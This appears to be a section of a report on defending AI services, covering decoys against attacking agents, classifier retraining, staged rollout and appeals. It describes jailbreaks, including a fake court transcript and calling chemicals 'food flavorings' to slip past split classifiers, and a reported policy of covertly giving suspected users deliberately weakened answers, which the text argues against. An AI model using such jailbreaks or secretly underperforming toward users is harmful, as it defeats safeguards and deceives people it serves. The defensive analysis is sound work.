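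The researchers also gave some participants an extra sentence warning that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any. They randomly assigned people to four groups: 35 had neither decoys nor a warning, 28 had only the warning, 30 had only decoys and 30 had both.

Combining decoys with a warning had the greatest effect on how people attacked, compared with the group that had neither. Cordeiro and colleagues report that participants who received a warning made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. In earlier research, one survey concluded that decoys work much better when attackers don't know about them, whereas other researchers argued that suspicious attackers start to see traps in ordinary faults.

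Other experiments with people suggest that deception works. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual computers stopped participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a questionnaire with 47 participants in which deception reduced the chance of identifying a real security weakness by about 22%.

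These results support announcing that a service uses decoys without saying where they are. However, the participants were professionals at work, who lost time to decoys but did not risk prison. Criminals might be more cautious or choose another target.

The effect on AI agents is less clear. Roh and colleagues told both of their attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and the defence still protected most of the applications. But when Cordeiro and colleagues gave agents detailed clues, the agents became much better at recognising honeypots. An operator who announces decoys should therefore keep the announcement general, because publishing a description of the fake files would help attackers far more than it would worry them.

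### Deciding when to change a decoy

If a planted decoy raises no alarms, attackers may have recognised it, never reached it, or not attacked at all. The operator needs a separate count of attacks to tell these cases apart. Suppose attackers usually try a planted password in 60% of the attacks that other detectors find, but in only six of the latest 20. If nothing had changed, a count of six or fewer would occur less than 1% of the time. The comparison leaves out attacks that every detector missed, which may come from the most careful attackers.

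The operator can then use the log to decide what to change. If attackers never opened the folder that holds the password, the operator should move the password. Ghifiardi's results suggest putting it somewhere an attacker has to look, such as the place where a real leak used to be. If attackers opened the file but didn't use the password, they may have recognised it as a decoy. This is more likely if they also repeated a request with small changes, tried a deliberately wrong password or left straight after a test.

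None of these signs proves that attackers have learned to recognise a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's runs, none of the five attacking agents used the fake key because they ran out of time. An operator could check by randomly showing the old decoy in some sessions and a new one in others. If attackers use only the new one, they have probably learned to recognise the old one. If they ignore both, the attackers or their methods may have changed. None of the studies here tested this procedure, and a small service might wait months for enough attacks.

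When a decoy's content gives it away, the operator should change the part that attackers recognised. A new password won't help if they recognised the decoy because its server accepts any password. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a honeypot's welcome messages, files and network services made it significantly harder to detect. In *Say Shibboleth*, an AI agent helps to build a candidate trap and test it on attacking agents, then revises it using records of the attacks and the attackers' comments. Traps can also overfit to the agents used to revise them, so designers need to test them on other agents.

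The number of decoys is a separate choice. If attackers have learned to test for decoys, the signalling game suggests adding more decoys or increasing the penalty for touching one. More decoys also give honest people and agents more chances to touch one by mistake.

Each time a decoy is changed, engineers have to check that the new version doesn't interfere with anything real, and it may attract honest agents in ways that the old one didn't. An attacker who returns to find three files replaced and the rest untouched can also guess that those three were fake. The operator can reduce this risk by changing decoys at the same time as real files and passwords.

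A simple model shows how to balance these costs. Suppose a change does as much harm as missing *R* attacks, and that a decoy becomes gradually less effective, so that after *t* months it misses *st* more attacks a month than a new one would. If the operator changes it every *T* months, the average monthly cost is

*R*/*T* + *sT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*R*/*s*). With *R* at 8 and *s* at 1, the best interval is four months, at a cost equal to four missed attacks a month. Changing the decoy every month would cost 8.5, and changing it once a year would cost about 6.7. In this example, changing too often is worse than hardly changing at all.

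Attackers can also learn to recognise a decoy suddenly, for example when someone publishes a way to detect it. The operator should then replace it without waiting for the next scheduled change. If attackers recognise every new version within days, the design probably has a flaw that the changes don't fix, and changing it more often won't help. If there is no sign that attackers recognise a decoy, *s* is close to zero and the operator should leave the decoy unchanged.

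However often the operator replaces fake passwords, they should keep the alarms on the old ones, because an attacker may wait months before trying a copied password. Keeping these alarms takes almost no effort.

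## Deciding which updates run automatically

An operator who learns from attacks has to decide which changes a program can make alone and which need a person's approval. The companies that run the largest services have published some of their decisions.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide the work

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections cover models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's plan for these protections allows one to ten days for quick adjustments and weeks to months for a new kind of defence. The choice between them depends on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, how much effort a fix would take and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

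Anthropic can produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one to two hours, but deploying it can take days. In one test, engineers split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same red-teaming data, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new jailbreak would.

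People make some of the decisions. Anthropic's staff vet each customer who asks for an exemption from the classifiers and, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), can switch the classifiers back on if they suspect misuse. If new evidence seriously weakens the case that the safeguards are good enough, a named officer has 30 days to investigate and act. Anthropic doesn't disclose in either document who approves a retrained classifier or whether one can go live without approval.

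Some weaknesses require a redesign, which a retraining program would not produce. An earlier Anthropic system checked prompts with one classifier and replies with another. Attackers got the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together. Red-teamers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the new system and 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one, though two is too few for a precise comparison.

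OpenAI has published more about how it handles accounts, such as its human review before some suspensions, than about retraining. Anthropic says it is also using "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests to its Opus 5 model, but it doesn't list the signals.

### What the published error rates count

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with broad classifiers. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests go to a less capable Opus model, much as they do for Opus 5.

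This fallback does less harm than a refusal, but it can still be a nuisance. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a case where the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, though Fable answered it normally soon afterwards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, so outside testers who ran it were actually testing the older model.

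Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged 0.05% of individual queries to a different model. These rates may be closer than they look, because a long session contains many queries that a classifier could flag. If each of 100 queries in a session had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of such sessions would contain at least one flag.

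Both figures include correct flags, so neither is a false positive rate. The closest figure Anthropic has published comes from a retrained classifier, which flagged 21.5% of advanced biology questions. Those questions are much closer to forbidden subjects than ordinary traffic is. In these documents, Anthropic doesn't give the share of harmless live requests that it flags, its exact thresholds, or a rule for withdrawing a bad update.

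The biology update of August 2026 sharply reduced fallbacks, but Anthropic deliberately kept a safety margin, so some requests that are very probably harmless still go to Opus 5. By contrast, the new hacking classifier described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. An operator that can send flagged requests to a capable model can tolerate a broader classifier than one that can only refuse them.

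### Comparing the updates

A program can safely make a change if a mistake would affect few people and the operator could quickly notice and undo it. Restoring an old setting doesn't always undo the harm, since a customer whose account reopens doesn't get back the work they lost.

| Update | Time needed | Who a mistake affects | How to undo it | What a program can do | What a person should approve |
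|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one known prompt | Minutes | Anyone who sends that text | Delete the block | Add a block that expires | Blocking similar wording |
| Move a threshold | Minutes | Anyone whose prompts score near it | Restore the old value | Tighten it briefly, within limits | Loosening it or going beyond the limits |
| Retrain a detector | Hours to days | Potentially anyone | Load the old version | Generate data, train and test | The examples and the release |
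| Change a planted decoy | Minutes to hours | Honest people or agents who touch it | Remove it, though attackers may have seen it | Replace one random password with another | A new type of decoy or a new location |
| Restrict an account | Seconds | One user or a whole organisation | Restore access, but not lost time | Add temporary checks | Suspension |

Even an exact block needs a check against harmless traffic. The last message in a long attack may be just "Continue", and blocking that word would interrupt thousands of ordinary conversations. The block's expiry date matters too, because researchers and journalists will want to quote a well-known jailbreak long after it has stopped working.

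Tightening a threshold should follow different rules from loosening it. Users complain within hours if a program makes the threshold too strict, but hardly anyone reports the extra attacks that get through when it is too loose. An operator could let a program tighten the threshold for three days by lowering it from 0.5 to no less than 0.4, as long as this flags at most an extra 0.5% of traffic. These limits also reduce what attackers can gain by flooding the service to move the threshold.

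Retraining needs human oversight because nobody can tell from a detector's weights whether it has learned a false rule, such as one about a particular company's name. Sangfor's release rule automates more of the release decision, although Ming and colleagues also mention a release review.

Changing a random string in a planted decoy hardly affects honest users, but a fake password in a new place might fool a legitimate AI agent. Whether to restrict an account depends on the user's intent, which a score can't establish, and a victim of prompt injection can look like an attacker. A short automatic block is still reasonable when an account tries a fake password, because waiting for a reviewer could give an attacker time to reach real data. The block should expire unless a reviewer extends it.

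### One update from report to release

Suppose the invented service with 1,000,000 prompts a day receives a report on Monday morning. Someone has found that the model answers forbidden questions if they appear in a fake court transcript. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The operator's policy requires staff to reproduce a jailbreak and find it in use by at least five unrelated accounts, unless the subject is so dangerous that one success is enough. On a private copy of the model, the transcript gets harmful answers to 14 of 20 questions that the model refuses when asked plainly. A search of the past 30 days' logs finds 46 similar transcripts. Reviewers confirm that 38, from 27 accounts, are attacks. The other eight are real transcripts that law students wanted to summarise. The reviewers also check every example for hidden instructions that might poison the training data.

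By 11 o'clock, a program has placed a seven-day block on the fixed part of the fake transcript. The block stops people who copy that text word for word but not those who rewrite it. Engineers then generate harmful and harmless training data and train a new detector.

| Test | Pass mark | Current detector | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 transcript attacks by staff who have not seen the training data | At least 90% caught | 24% | 97% | 94% |
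| 20 older kinds of attack | None more than 3 points below its best past result | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Five attack families, each left out of training in turn | At least 55% caught on average | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| 100,000 recent harmless prompts | At most 1.1% flagged | 1.00% | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 2,000 harmless legal prompts | At most 4% flagged | 2.0% | 11.5% | 2.6% |

The first candidate fails only the last test, flagging 230 of the 2,000 legal prompts, including several like our legal researcher's. Because legal prompts make up just 0.5% of traffic, this adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, and the operator would have missed the problem without a separate test. The engineers add real legal prompts from past false alarms to the training data, keeping them separate from the test set, and retrain. The second candidate passes, and a person approves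 it on Tuesday afternoon.

For the next day, the new detector scores all traffic but blocks nothing, as in Cunningham and colleagues' month-long trial. In the example, the service receives about 5,000 harmless legal prompts that day, and the new detector flags about 130 of them. The first candidate would have flagged about 575. Such a trial doesn't affect users, but it can't show how they or attackers will respond to the new refusals.

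On Wednesday afternoon, the new detector goes live for 1% of accounts, then for 10% on Thursday and all accounts on Friday. The operator assigns detectors by account rather than by prompt, because otherwise an attacker could resend a prompt until the old detector handled it.

At the 1% stage, the detector normally flags about 109 of 10,000 prompts a day, including false alarms. The program restores the old detector if the count reaches 140, which would rarely happen by chance if prompts were independent. Only about 50 prompts a day at this stage are legal prompts, too few to reliably reveal a problem with them. At the 10% stage there are about 500 legal prompts a day. The detector should flag 13 of them, and the program also restores the old detector if it flags 30.

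Rollback can be automatic because the operator already knows how the old detector behaves. A wave of real transcript attacks could trigger a rollback by mistake, but the block on the copied text stays in place while reviewers read the flagged prompts.

The operator schedules the review for three weeks after the full release, so that users have time to appeal and attackers have time to reword the transcript. The reviewer checks any appeals and reworded versions, and repeats the tests on legal prompts with newer examples. If the service deletes its logs after 30 days, a much later review would miss the earliest evidence.

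The full release takes four days. If attackers use the jailbreak 50 times a day and the temporary block stops 40 of those attempts, about 10 get through each day, or 40 over the four days. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a nerve agent, the operator should instead release the detector to everyone as soon as it passes the tests on attacks, and accept more false alarms while engineers fix the remaining problems. Operators have no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic (2026) has called for a shared industry standard.

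### Appeals against wrong flags

ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, lists several ways to contest a wrong flag. Users can click a thumbs-down on the fallback answer or send a command in Anthropic's coding tool, and developers who use the API can fill in an appeal form. Anthropic says these reports help it tune its classifiers, but doesn't promise each user a decision.

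Even a large service can staff a proper appeal process. The invented service produces 9,990 false alarms a day. If 2% of those users appeal and each case takes five minutes, the reviews take about 17 hours a day, which is work for two or three people. A successful appeal should correct the log entry and release the answer. It shouldn't exempt the account from future checks, since an attacker could win one appeal with a harmless prompt and then misuse the exemption.

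Wrong flags can also cost users money. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before producing any output, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks". The charge applies to requests flagged for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, or the development of leading language models, which were the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. This makes sense as a deterrent because free retries help attackers more than anyone else. But some innocent people will pay for a refusal, and Anthropic describes no refund for them. An operator that charges for refusals should refund users who appeal successfully.

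### Limits on keeping logs

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days. CMOtech UK reports that the company wants the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose other than safety. It is unclear whether this promise rules out training detectors on the data, because the second-stage classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe is itself a fine-tuned Claude model.

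Keeping logs for 30 days is a compromise that may satisfy neither Anthropic nor independent testers. Anthropic expects the weapons projects that worry it most to take weeks or months, so a 30-day log could contain only part of one. Some of the independent testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* withheld their private test prompts because of the retention rule.

An operator could store only flagged prompts and a random sample of 1,000 others each day. In the invented service, that would be about 12,000 prompts a day instead of 1,000,000. But the current detector misses about three-quarters of the transcript attacks, so Monday's search would have missed most of them. Keeping everything for a short time and confirmed attacks for longer seems a better compromise. Engineers need the text of old attacks to test later detectors but rarely need to know who sent it, so the operator can delete the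 account details.

### Whether a service may deceive suspects

Anthropic briefly put hidden limits on how Fable 5 handled requests about building leading language models, which gives some idea of how users react to deception. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original policy, under which Fable would still answer but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of trained weights. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

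Users could therefore receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports objections from AI researchers, developers and policy experts, including people who usually support Anthropic on safety. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguards because making visible ones robust against probing takes time, whereas it could target hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false alarms. When Anthropic reversed the policy, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives, so making the safeguards visible could inconvenience honest users.

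Supporters of deception can also argue that someone seeking help with a weapon has no right to know which defence stopped them. Security teams have long run fake servers without telling intruders. A service could also say in its terms that it sometimes misleads suspected attackers, which would give everyone some warning.

The main objection is that most of the people a service suspects may be innocent, including those who get decoy replies because of false alarms. General warnings help very little, since Anthropic had disclosed its policy in a 319-page document and users still felt deceived. Users also can't tell from a warning in the terms which answers to distrust.

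Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's motives. The hidden limits covered work that could compete with Anthropic's own. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Users couldn't test whether that was fair, because they couldn't see when the limits applied.

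Much of the disagreement about deception disappears when it is compared with refusal rather than with a harmful answer, because refusal withholds dangerous information just as well. Deception's only added benefits are that it wastes the attacker's time and gives them less information for their next attempt. These benefits are too small to justify misleading people whom a service merely suspects, even on catastrophic subjects, provided the service can refuse reliably.

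An operator can still run a slower check without announcing it, or decline to say which classifier blocked a request, because neither gives anyone a false answer to rely on. Planted decoys are also easier to justify than decoy replies, because people asking honest questions rarely encounter the planted ones.

Deception is easier to justify when the fake answers are meaningless strings sent to a confirmed automated search. Even then, if the suspicion is wrong, the operator should tell the customer which answers were fake.
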